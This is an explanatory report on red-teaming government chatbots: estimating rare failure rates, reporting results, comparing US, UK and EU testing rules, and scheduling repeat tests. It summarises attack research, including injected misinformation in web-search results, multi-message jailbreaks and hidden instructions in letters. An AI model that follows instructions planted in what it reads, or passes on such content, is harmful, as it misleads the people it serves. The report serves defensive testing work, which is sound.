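A test round can miss rare failures that are likely to happen in a busy service. If one ordinary question in 10,000 led to a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 questions would probably miss the problem. But the 15,000 questions that GOV.UK Chat received in its first seven weeks in the app would have a 78% chance of triggering it at least once.

One way to predict such failures is to measure near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each test query, even for queries that the model normally refused. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extended the line from the ten highest-scoring queries to estimate the score of the worst query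 they would expect in a much larger set.

The method used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, but it may be enough to show whether a larger test is worth the money. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers do not adapt, so it is better suited to forecasting ordinary use than to forecasting what a skilled attacker could do.

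Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity so that rare failures become more common, then correct for the change. They sample replies from the altered version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered version. A harmful reply that the altered version is 100 times as likely to produce counts as one hundredth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition.

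An agency that rents a commercial model cannot alter it in this way, though it could ask the supplier to run the test. The estimate would still apply only to one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes an approach that is easier for an agency to use. Testers try each request a few times, count the successes, and use those counts to predict the success rate after many more tries. The prediction is uncertain for requests that never succeeded, because five refusals in a row are consistent with a success rate of zero or of several per cent.

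### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a success rate measures and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. A risk owner also needs to know how hard the testers tried and what they left out. The caseworker example might produce this report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Test copy, with the model identifier, system prompt and filter settings recorded on 2 March |
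| Attackers | One outside specialist and two caseworkers, 60 hours in total, able to read the system prompt |
| Definition of success | The summary leaves out or changes a fact that could affect a payment |
| Attempts | 800 core letters and 200 fresh letters, one try each |
| Attack success rate, core | 24 of 800, or 3% (95% interval 2.0% to 4.4%) |
| Attack success rate, fresh | 16 of 200, or 8% (5.0% to 12.6%) |
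| Previous version, same core | 10 of 800, or 1.3% |
| Worst failure | The summary said that a claimant wanted to withdraw |
| Judging | Staff read every reply that the LLM judge flagged and 200 of the others, and found no missed successes |
| False block rate | 6 of 400 genuine letters, or 1.5% (0.7% to 3.2%) |
| Not tested | Letters in Welsh, repeated tries, and attacks spread over several letters |

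The false block rate is below the 2% pass mark, but its interval extends above 2%. If the rate stayed at 1.5%, the testers would need about 3,000 genuine letters to bring the whole interval under 2%. The risk owner has to decide whether to test that many or accept the uncertainty.

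## Checking how often the rules require testing

The law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union hardly ever sets a date for repeating a red-team test. Several rules require testing before launch or "periodic" checks afterwards, but none of the main ones sets an interval for red teaming a public body's chatbot. The fixed intervals that exist mostly come from rules on network and cloud security.

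An agency has to check whom each rule binds, whether it is compulsory, what it covers and when testing is due. For example, a strict annual testing requirement may bind only the cloud supplier, and a document that uses "shall" throughout may still be voluntary.

### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management policy for the US executive branch. In April 2025 it issued the main federal rule, memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum binds executive agencies but does not cover national security systems. Its testing duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

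An agency must test such a system before deployment. If it rents a model it cannot inspect, it must use another method, such as querying the service and observing the replies. After launch it must "conduct testing and periodic human review", where feasible. OMB does not define "periodic", but each agency must include a schedule for reassessment in the system's impact assessment, along with requirements for reassessing it after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. This would presumably include most replacements of the model behind a chatbot.

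Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. So a federal agency may well be bound to a testing interval that it chose itself.

M-25-21 never mentions red teaming. It lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the sources of risk, so an agency would struggle to justify ignoring attackers altogether. But an agency that had asked its chatbot only ordinary questions could still argue that it had tested before deployment.

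The previous memo, M-24-10, was stricter. It required human review at least once a year and after significant modifications, with renewed testing in real-world conditions. Langevin (2026) compares the two memos in *Who Governs Government AI*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, and notes that the new one lets each agency decide how often and how thoroughly to reassess.

M-25-21 does keep an annual deadline for waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. The schedule for reconsidering a waived test is therefore firmer than the schedule for repeating a completed one. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

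The testing requirement does not cover many systems because agencies do not classify them as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes August guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM applied M-25-21 as current policy and concluded that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's output provides the justification for the decision.

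Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that such a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision and still avoid the safeguards. Other agencies had used similar reasoning in their published lists of AI systems.

The same reasoning could exempt the imaginary caseworker assistant. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims. If caseworkers read every letter and use the summary only to find the relevant passage, the summary is probably not a principal basis. It probably becomes one if they stop reading the letters, and the testing duty then applies even though the software has not changed. An agency that relies on human review to stay outside the high-impact category should check that the review still happens. If an agency decides that a system covered by the presumption is not high-impact,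 it must record its reasons and publish a summary of them.

### Buying a language model

A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), covers language models that agencies buy. It requires new contracts to address whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and documentation on the model, system or data.

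The memo mentions red teaming only in the additional information that an agency may request, and only as a way to protect against "incidents of bias in generated output". A vendor could fully answer that request without testing for jailbreaks or leaks of personal data. The memo sets no testing interval and expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The main criticism of M-26-04 is that vendors can evaluate themselves. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that vendors decide how much detail to provide and can tune their models to do well on familiar benchmarks. Hickok adds that OMB's general memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation but M-26-04 does not. Agencies also have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts.

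The criticism applies most strongly to systems outside the high-impact category. Under M-25-21, an agency must have its own testing plan for a high-impact system, and a reviewer who took no part in development must examine the impact assessment. For an ordinary information chatbot, federal AI policy may require no test results beyond those in the vendor's documents.

### Federal security rules

The most relevant technical advice is in the Generative AI Profile, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. It suggests red teaming for prompt injection and disclosure of personal or confidential information, and regularly evaluating ways to bypass safety measures. The profile is voluntary and sets no testing interval.

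NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has more force because federal agencies must select from it to protect their information systems. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* reproduces its penetration testing control, which requires tests at an "organization-defined frequency". Each agency sets that frequency, so its security plan is the first place to look for a binding interval.

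The control is part of the "high" baseline, which is meant for systems whose compromise would do severe damage. This classification is separate from high-impact AI, and many chatbots will fall below it. An optional addition to the control, also reproduced by Open Security Architecture, covers red team exercises that imitate attempts to compromise an organisation's systems. The organisation chooses which exercises to run.

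NIST is adapting these controls to AI through sets of adjustments called overlays. In a January draft outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed including penetration testing and said that overlays could recommend values for the blanks agencies now fill in themselves. A later overlay for generative AI could therefore recommend how often to test. NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027, but on 20 October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed the generative AI overlay only as a proposed use case.

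The project's new name follows a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old term, so anyone checking for a replacement rule needs to search for both.

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for federal use. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers certified in Classes B to D to undergo an independent assessment "at least once per year". Providers can follow either of two routes.

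- On the Rev5 route, the annual assessment must include penetration testing for Class B, and independent penetration testing and red team exercises for Classes C and D. Any control with negative findings must go into the next assessment, and every applicable control must come up at least once every three years.
- On the 20x route, the annual assessment must include all of FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators. The assessment rule does not list individual tests.

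On both routes, assessors must check that the measures work. FedRAMP tells them not to rely on documentation or screenshots. Providers could adopt the new rules from July 2026. Those with existing certifications must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period tied to their first assessment after that date.

An agency should not treat the provider's annual assessment as a test of its own chatbot. The red team control calls for simulated attempts to compromise the provider's systems, so a provider could probably satisfy it by having a team try to break into its servers, without attempting any jailbreaks. The assessment also usually leaves out the prompts, files and permissions that the agency adds.

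### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, does not require red teaming, but it gives a defence to a defendant who discovers a violation through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. Another defence involves an internal review and substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework, so the Act gives some legal weight to the Profile, which is otherwise voluntary.

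The Act also requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The defence may encourage organisations to look for failures, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

### The United Kingdom

UK public bodies have plenty of guidance on testing AI. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, tells departments to test a chatbot fully before deployment and to check the live tool regularly. The *AI Testing Framework for the Public Sector* calls for testing throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. Neither document is law, and neither specifies how many months should pass between tests.

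DSIT's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is worded more like a legal text. Under the code, organisations that operate AI systems "shall" test them before deployment, and independent security testers are recommended. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The word "shall" marks what an organisation must do if it chooses to follow the code, though a department could make the code compulsory for its own teams through internal policy.

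The IT Health Check comes closest to requiring testing at a fixed interval. Bodies connected to the Public Services Network, a shared government network, have had to commission one every year to keep their connection. The required check focuses on networks, servers and devices. DSIT included jailbreak testing in the check for GOV.UK Chat, but another body could pass without testing how its chatbot responds to an attacker.

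Data protection law is binding and applies more widely. Article 32 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating" the measures that protect personal data. That requirement would cover GOV.UK Chat's personal data filter and the permissions on a benefits agency's claim files, but not a guardrail against political rhetoric. The law sets no testing interval, but after a leak the Information Commissioner could ask an agency when it last tested its controls and why it thought it was testing often enough.

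### The European Union and elsewhere

The EU's GDPR contains the same duty to test security measures regularly. The AI Act adds duties that depend on whether an organisation makes a general-purpose model, provides a system or deploys one.

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only from the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their evaluations must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Act sets no interval for the testing. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act generally calls for signatories to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

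The provider of a high-risk system must test it before it goes into service, using measures and thresholds set in advance. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies that deploy high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. None of these duties requires deployers to test the system by attacking it.

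A public body can be a provider as well as a deployer. A benefits agency that buys a finished tool for assessing eligibility is normally the deployer. If it builds the tool on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's testing duties.

The Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use, but not answering general questions about published guidance. It exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, so much the same argument could arise over the caseworker assistant in Europe as in the United States.

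A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until December 2027, an EU benefits agency's most direct legal duty to test comes from the GDPR.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to review their impact assessments on a schedule they set themselves. Australia's Information Security Manual calls for independent assessment of outsourced cloud services at least every 24 months, twice FedRAMP's interval.

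| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires someone to test | Stated frequency | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies | High-impact AI | Before deployment, then on the agency's own schedule | In force |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | US agencies buying language models | Nothing, though agencies must collect vendors' documents | None | Expires 11 December 2027 unless extended |
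| NIST Generative AI Profile | Nobody | Nothing, though it suggests red teaming | "Regularly", for some checks | Voluntary |
| NIST penetration testing control | US agencies, mainly for "high" baseline systems | Information systems | The agency decides | In force, with a generative AI overlay planned |
| FedRAMP assessment rules | Certified cloud providers | The cloud service | At least once a year | Optional since July 2026, mandatory from January 2027 |
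| Texas AI law | Developers, deployers and some public bodies | Nothing, though red teaming can support a defence | None | In force |
| UK AI Playbook and AI Testing Framework | Nobody by law | AI systems, as guidance | Before launch and regularly afterwards | Guidance |
| UK AI cyber security code | Organisations that adopt it | AI models and systems | Before deployment and after major updates | Voluntary |
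| UK IT Health Check | Bodies on the Public Services Network | Mainly networks, servers and devices | Every year | A condition of connection |
| UK and EU GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data | Security of personal data | "Regularly" | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Model makers | The model, including adversarial testing | None | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers | The high-risk system | Before it goes into service | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

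### Fixed or risk-based intervals

The main advantage of a fixed legal interval is that it is easy to enforce. An auditor can show that an agency missed an annual test by comparing two dates, but has to argue about the system and its risks to show that a "periodic" review came too late. A common interval also makes agencies easier to compare, and it protects the testing budget in years when managers would rather spend the money on new features.

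Langevin also worries that some agencies are less able than others to set their own rules. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, while the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a much smaller body, was still developing its procedures. If each agency designs its own safeguards, people may get weaker protection from the smaller agency because it has fewer staff.

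Agencies do not always follow binding rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI policies and found that nearly half of agencies had not published compulsory lists of their AI systems. The researchers could count the missing lists because agencies were clearly required to publish them, but late reviews would be much harder to count when no rule sets a deadline.

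A risk-based approach responds to the changes that weaken a chatbot. If the law instead required a test every January and the supplier replaced the model in February, the agency could comply for the next 11 months with results from a model it no longer used. A single interval for all systems would also make a council test a chatbot that gives library opening hours as often as an assistant that can open claim files, although skilled testers are scarce.

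Fixed dates can also encourage a routine in which the same firm runs the same prompts every year and reports another pass. The experiments on adaptive attackers suggest that such a pass would be little evidence that the guardrails work. FedRAMP's interval could lead to this problem because the rule specifies when an assessment must cover red team exercises but leaves their content largely to the provider.

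The weakness of risk-based rules is that the agency judges its own risk. The officials who would have to pay for a new test also decide whether an update is "significant" or a use is "high-impact", and they may be under pressure to decide that it is not. OPM's chief information officer described some agencies as "overly cautious" for treating all AI in hiring as high-impact. OMB has reduced uniform requirements elsewhere too. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB withdrew two government-wide memos on software security in January. Even a careful agency will miss a re-test trigger if its supplier changes the model without telling it.

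A rule can combine the two approaches, as M-24-10 did by requiring a review every year and another after any significant modification. The annual review catches changes that nobody noticed, and the additional review keeps a known change from waiting until the next annual date. Langevin offers no evidence that agencies found or fixed more failures under that rule, so the argument for combining the approaches rests on incentives rather than measured results.

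The rule should also specify what counts as a test. For a system that affects benefits or holds personal data, it could require attacks on the deployed system by testers who are free to change their methods as they go. Without this requirement, an agency could meet an annual deadline by replaying last year's prompts. An agency can write the interval and the minimum content of the test into its own security plan or impact assessment without waiting for legislation.

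## Setting the schedule for repeat tests

Hardly any laws say when to repeat the tests, so an agency usually has to set its own schedule. The right interval depends mainly on how quickly test results go out of date. Results can go out of date when the supplier changes the model, the agency changes the system around it, different people start using the system, or attackers learn something new.

### Why results expire

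Suppliers sometimes change a model without telling their customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software uses a rented model) at ten providers over more than four months. The researchers looked for shifts in the probabilities that each model gave to a single word or word fragment, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. If they tracked every endpoint throughout, that is an average of at most about 0.6 suspected changes per endpoint a year. When asked about the changes, Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

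All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The company hosting such a model can still alter how it runs, even though customers might expect it to stay the same. The model's name in an agency's version record is therefore weak evidence that the model in use is the one the testers attacked.

A newer model may well be safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, and attacks generally succeeded less often against newer models, most clearly within the same family. *SoK* (2026) compared models released from 2023 to 2025 and also found a large gap between earlier and later generations. An agency might conclude from this that it needs to test only when it delays an upgrade.

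It would be a mistake to skip a repeat test because of the long-term trend, which is a poor guide to any single update. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), resistance to the same attacks improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, then lost most of that gain in the next point release, Fable 5.1. The weakest areas also changed, for example from operational and technical requests in Opus 4.8 to informational ones in Fable 5. The study covers only three models from one company, but the drop came in a point release, the kind of update that a busy team would accept without a new test.

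Old attacks may also be a poor test of a new model. One method in *SoK* succeeded at least 91% of the time against six models and at most 5% of the time against four others. Even retraining a model in the same way changes which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models trained separately from the same recipe. The patterns of successful prompts had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

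The researchers also gave the same training run different safety data. The patterns still had a correlation of about 0.90 on jailbreaks written by people, but only about 0.31 on a public collection called WildJailbreak. If all of an agency's stored attacks resembled the jailbreaks written by people, it might see almost no difference after a supplier changed its safety training. A regression suite should therefore draw its attacks from several sources.

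Changes the agency makes itself can matter just as much. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that search the web. Each of its 300 test cases consisted of a harmless question and one unreliable page added to the search results. An attack succeeded if the assistant passed on the page's misinformation, advertising or other harmful content. With the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate was 90.5% when the software ran one search using the question's exact words, 77.8% when the model chose its own searches, and 57.4% in a "deep research" setup that splits the question up and looks for gaps in what it has found.

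Much of this difference came from how many searches the assistant ran. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time when it chose its own searches and could run up to nine, but only 37% of the time when the software forced it to run all nine. Giving the model fewer results from each search also made attacks more successful. A developer might change either setting to save money or speed up replies without realising that it affects security. The percentages do not apply to GOV.UK Chat, which searches only GOV.UK pages, but its developers also have to decide how many passages to give the model.

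IMDA advises rerunning the full test set after any change to the system prompt, because an instruction that fixes one kind of failure may cause another.

There is much less evidence about changes in users. IMDA cites them as a reason to re-test but offers no measurements. GOV.UK Chat's move from recruited volunteers to anyone with the app was an obvious change, but others are gradual. An agency can check its logs for gradual changes, such as a growing share of questions in Polish or more late-night conversations with people in distress.

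Finally, new attacks can make a result obsolete even if the system hasn't changed, as Nasr and colleagues showed by adapting their attacks to published defences. The most resistant models in *SoK* had an average attack success rate of about 17% across all methods, but advanced attacks spread over several messages could still succeed more than half the time. A system tested only against older, single-message attacks may therefore look much safer than it is. Attackers may not need to be experts either, since in the study of the Claude models, an attacking model found the failures within days without human help.

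None of these studies measures how long a test result typically stays valid, which is what an agency most needs to know.

### No agreed interval

NIST treats the timing of checks on live AI systems as an unsolved problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) collects questions from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants asked "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also asked whether the cadence should depend on the passage of time, particular events or both. From the literature, the report adds questions about what should trigger a re-evaluation, when re-evaluation should stop, and whether it should stop once more powerful models are in use.

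Rao and colleagues record these questions without answering them. They cover monitoring in general, including of costs and user satisfaction as well as security, but the same questions apply to red teaming. Participants also described practical obstacles, such as keeping up with suppliers' rapid releases and relying on outside evaluations that are "often one-off events".

The companies that make the models seldom commit to a clear schedule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including how often each company promises to evaluate its models. On that criterion, Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would require a new evaluation. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every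 three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less.

The companies did worse on promises to check that their safeguards still work. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43% each, and six companies scored 10% or less. These ratings cover written policies on catastrophic risks as they stood in 2025, so a company may test more or less often than its policy implies. Still, an agency should not assume that its supplier regularly re-tests the safeguards the agency depends on. It can ask when the supplier last tested them and which version it tested.

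### Calendar, triggers and continuous testing

Testing on a fixed schedule can catch changes that nobody noticed, but it may catch them late. If rounds are quarterly, a flaw that appears the day after one round goes nearly three months before anyone looks for it, and the average wait is about six and a half weeks.

Testing after a trigger lets the agency test changes it knows about sooner. It misses changes the supplier makes without telling the agency, and it misses new attacks on an unchanged system unless the agency counts news of an attack as a trigger.

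Agencies can detect some unannounced model changes themselves. *You've Changed* (2025) describes sending a model the same prompts at different times and using a statistical test to judge whether both sets of replies came from the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, because it uses conditions in which even a tiny change to the model visibly alters its output. The study applied it to 131 endpoints at 34 providers. These methods show that a model has changed but not whether it has become less safe, so agencies should repeat their red team tests when a change is detected.

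Some changes, such as the daily updates to GOV.UK Chat's search index, happen too often for each one to trigger a full round of tests. For routine content updates, it is more practical to include recently changed pages in a frequent automated test and save the full round for when a new kind of source is added, such as letters from the public.

Continuous testing uses software to replay old attacks or generate new ones every day or week. It finds returning failures quickly and costs little per attempt, but it covers only the kinds of failure its designers chose to test for. People also still have to read the results, so an agency that has time to review them only at the end of each quarter is in effect testing quarterly.

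IMDA's Starter Kit recommends a mixture of calendar and triggers, with a different amount of testing in each of three situations.

- For a scheduled review, the agency runs a small, targeted part of its original tests "as a dipstick". It does this more often if outdated information would be dangerous, as with clinical guidance, and expands the selection after larger changes.
- When feedback from users reveals a subject that the tests have missed, the agency updates the tests to cover it.
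- After a significant change, such as a new model, system prompt, feature or connection to another system, the agency repeats the same tests and compares the results.

This is a sensible way to divide a small budget. However, repeating the same tests after a model change can show only whether the model handles known attacks differently, so I would add new attacks. The agency also needs to retest when new attacks are published or the model's behaviour changes without explanation, neither of which IMDA lists as a trigger.

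### A weekly cycle of attack and retraining

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a much faster schedule, in which the company Astroware AI hardens its input filter, HaloGuard, in seven-day cycles. For the first four days, outside red teamers submit attacks against an assistant that has tools and sits behind a fixed version of the filter. An LLM judge scores each content attack as a full success, a partial success or a refusal. For leaks, the software looks for the exact secrets the organisers planted, because an invented but plausible password could fool the judge. The organisers reward attacks for quality and novelty and remove near-duplicates.

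In the remaining three days, the developers use the successful attacks to retrain the filter. The next week's attackers face the new version.

Keeping the filter fixed for four days ties each result to a known version. Paying for new attacks gives attackers a reason to look beyond what worked last week. Most agencies cannot retrain a filter every week, but they can follow the same steps more slowly by freezing a version, attacking it, repairing it and attacking the repaired version.

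Astroware AI reports good results for the filter. Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller of its two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. But these figures describe a finished filter and do not show how much the weekly cycle contributed. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves for future work a run of the cycle long enough to publish a curve of the filter's resistance from version to version.

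The filter was far worse in some languages. The smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in the Indic (South Asian) language group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group. The weekly contest probably would not reveal this, because entrants must write in English and earn rewards for getting harmful requests through. Any agency that copies the cycle should also run legitimate requests in every language it supports, especially after each repair.

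### Estimating the best interval

A simple calculation can help an agency choose between monthly and yearly testing. The version here is my own illustration with invented inputs. It resembles the calculations engineers use to decide how often to inspect machinery.

Suppose a round costs C pounds and takes place every T days. New flaws appear at a rate of r per day, and each does h pounds of harm per day until a round finds it. The harm might consist of staff time spent correcting wrong advice, for example, or compensation. A flaw is equally likely to appear at any point between two rounds, so it waits T/2 days on average. The average cost per day is then:

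C/T + rhT/2

The first part is the cost of testing, which falls as the interval gets longer, and the second is the harm from undiscovered flaws, which rises. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

T = √(2C/(rh))

If a round by skilled testers costs £20,000, a new flaw appears every 60 days and each flaw does £500 of harm a day, the best interval between rounds is about 69 days. The table shows the results for other intervals.

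| Days between rounds | Testing cost per day | Harm per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £667 | £125 | £792 |
| 69 | £290 | £288 | £577 |
| 91 (quarterly) | £220 | £379 | £599 |
| 182 (twice a year) | £110 | £758 | £868 |
| 365 (yearly) | £55 | £1,521 | £1,576 |

Quarterly testing costs about 4% more than the best interval, so an agency can round the interval to fit a convenient date. Yearly testing costs almost three times as much, even though it would need the smallest testing budget.

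For an automated run that costs £200, the same formula gives an interval of about seven days. This interval applies only if the run can find the flaws in question, which is optimistic for software that replays a fixed list of prompts.

Even skilled testers miss flaws. If each round has a chance d of finding a given flaw, finding it takes 1/d rounds on average, so the average wait becomes T(1/d − 1/2) days instead of T/2. If d is 0.5, the average wait is one and a half intervals, and the best interval for the £20,000 round falls from 69 days to 40. This assumes that each round's chance of finding the flaw doesn't depend on earlier rounds. If the same testers try the same attacks each time, they will probably miss the same flaws again, and testing more often will not help much. Changing the testers or their methods would help more.

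Nobody will know h precisely, but because the formula takes a square root, a fourfold error in h changes the best interval only by a factor of two. If each flaw does £2,000 of harm a day instead of £500, the best interval falls from 69 days to about 35. If each does £125, it rises to about 139 days. In either case, an agency that tested every 69 days would have a total cost only 25% above the minimum.

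The rate r is harder to estimate, especially before an agency has run several rounds. Later rounds are more useful than the first, which finds flaws that have built up since the system was designed. If a round finds three flaws that have appeared since the previous round 90 days earlier, a reasonable starting estimate is one new flaw every 30 days. The published rate of silent model changes, about 0.6 a year for each endpoint, cannot replace this estimate, because a model change may introduce several flaws or none.

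Flaws also tend to appear in groups, whereas the formula assumes a steady rate. A new model may introduce five in one day after months with none. This is a good reason to test immediately after a big change and use the formula only between such changes.

The formula also assumes that the agency repairs flaws on the day it finds them. If repairs take 30 days, the delay adds £250 a day of harm in the £20,000 example, regardless of the interval between tests. This is almost as much as the harm from waiting for the next round, so an agency with slow repairs may gain more by hiring a developer than by booking another test.

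This calculation does not work for catastrophic harm. If the caseworker assistant reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, someone could die, and it would make no sense to average that harm over the days before the next round of tests. Testing more often is also the wrong remedy, because the harm may happen on the first day. The agency should instead prevent the assistant from accessing such records, and switch it off if a test shows that it still can.

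### The risk of false assurance

The case for cheap automated weekly runs is strong, but a manager who sees 50 passes in a row may cancel the expert round, even though every run used the same attacks.

Evidence supports the objection. For one thing, a stored attack may fail by luck. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and scored each reply from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores covered the full range. A suite that tries each attack once can therefore miss a serious weakness. Frequent runs help here, though, because each one gives the attack another chance to work.

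Repeating the tests does not, however, fix a suite that lacks some attacks or includes attacks that can no longer work. Dong and colleagues warn that a test may produce no unsafe replies because the attack was never feasible. Before accepting a test case, they checked that the attack worked on a baseline assistant and that the harmful result did not occur without the planted page. An agency can do a similar check by running its suite every few months on a copy of the system with the guardrails turned off. If almost every attack still fails, the model is refusing them without the guardrails' help, and the suite no longer tests the guardrails.

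The agency can remedy stale attacks by replacing some of them. In the *SafeSearch* experiments, test cases that had defeated a stronger model remained more effective than those that had defeated only a weaker one. The researchers could also reuse a case by generating its unreliable page with a newer date, which made the case only slightly less effective. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that differences in method can be hard to tell from differences in robustness, so the agency should run the old and new suites once on the same version of the system.

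The interval formula shows how much expert testing an automated run can replace. Suppose the weekly run quickly finds 60% of new flaws but can never find the other 40%. The experts then need to find one flaw every 150 days instead of one every 60, and the best interval for their £20,000 round rises from 69 days to about 110. Automation therefore justifies holding expert rounds less often, but not cancelling them. Cancelling them would save the agency about £67,000 a year in fees but cause about £155,000 of additional harm in the first year alone, as flaws the software cannot find accumulated.

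The agency can replace the 60% with its own estimate. It takes the flaws that experts and users have reported over the past year, leaves the corresponding attacks out of the automated suite, and checks how many of them the software finds in a copy of the old version. If the software finds only one in five flaws, the experts should return about every 77 days.

The objection is a good reason to limit what people conclude from automated runs, but not to run fewer of them. The weekly report should use the wording "no known failure has returned" instead of "the system is safe", and give the date of the last expert round beside it.

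### Two sample schedules

The low-risk service in this example is a council chatbot that answers questions about library opening hours and events. It reads published pages, cannot look up borrowers and has no tools. The high-risk service is the imaginary caseworker assistant, which can open claim files.

| When | Library chatbot | Caseworker assistant |
|---|---|---|
| At every change to the model, system prompt, filters or search settings | Full regression suite, three tries per attack | Full regression suite, ten tries per attack, and attempts to obtain planted claim files from every type of account. For a new model or tool, a day of attacks by a skilled person as well |
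| Weekly | Model change check and a sample of 50 attacks and legitimate requests | Model change check, full suite, and an automated attacker writing new letters with hidden instructions |
| Quarterly | A member of staff spends half a day reading complaints, refusals and a sample of conversations, then updates the suite | Expert round with fresh attacks. People also check a new sample of the LLM judge's verdicts |
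| Yearly | Two days of attacks by someone outside the product team, and a review of whether the service is still low-risk | A longer round by a different team, covering staff procedures and supplier access as well as the software. The risk owner reviews the schedule |

All the attacks run on a copy of the system where possible, and the agency compares the copy with the live service after each release.

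The formula roughly supports these intervals. For the caseworker assistant, a quarterly expert round falls between the best intervals of 69 days without automated testing and 110 days with good automation. For the library chatbot, suppose a round costs £5,000, a new flaw appears every 120 days and each flaw causes £10 of harm a day. The best interval is then 346 days, or about a year.

These dates are the longest the agency should wait. Several events should bring a test forward.

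- **An unexplained change in the model.** The agency runs the full suite the same day and asks the supplier what happened. If the caseworker assistant fails a test on planted files, the agency switches off its access to claim files until it has found the cause.
- **A new tool, data source, permission, language or group of users.** The agency tests the new part before launch. If the library chatbot gains the ability to renew loans, it needs access to borrowers' accounts and should move to a stricter schedule.
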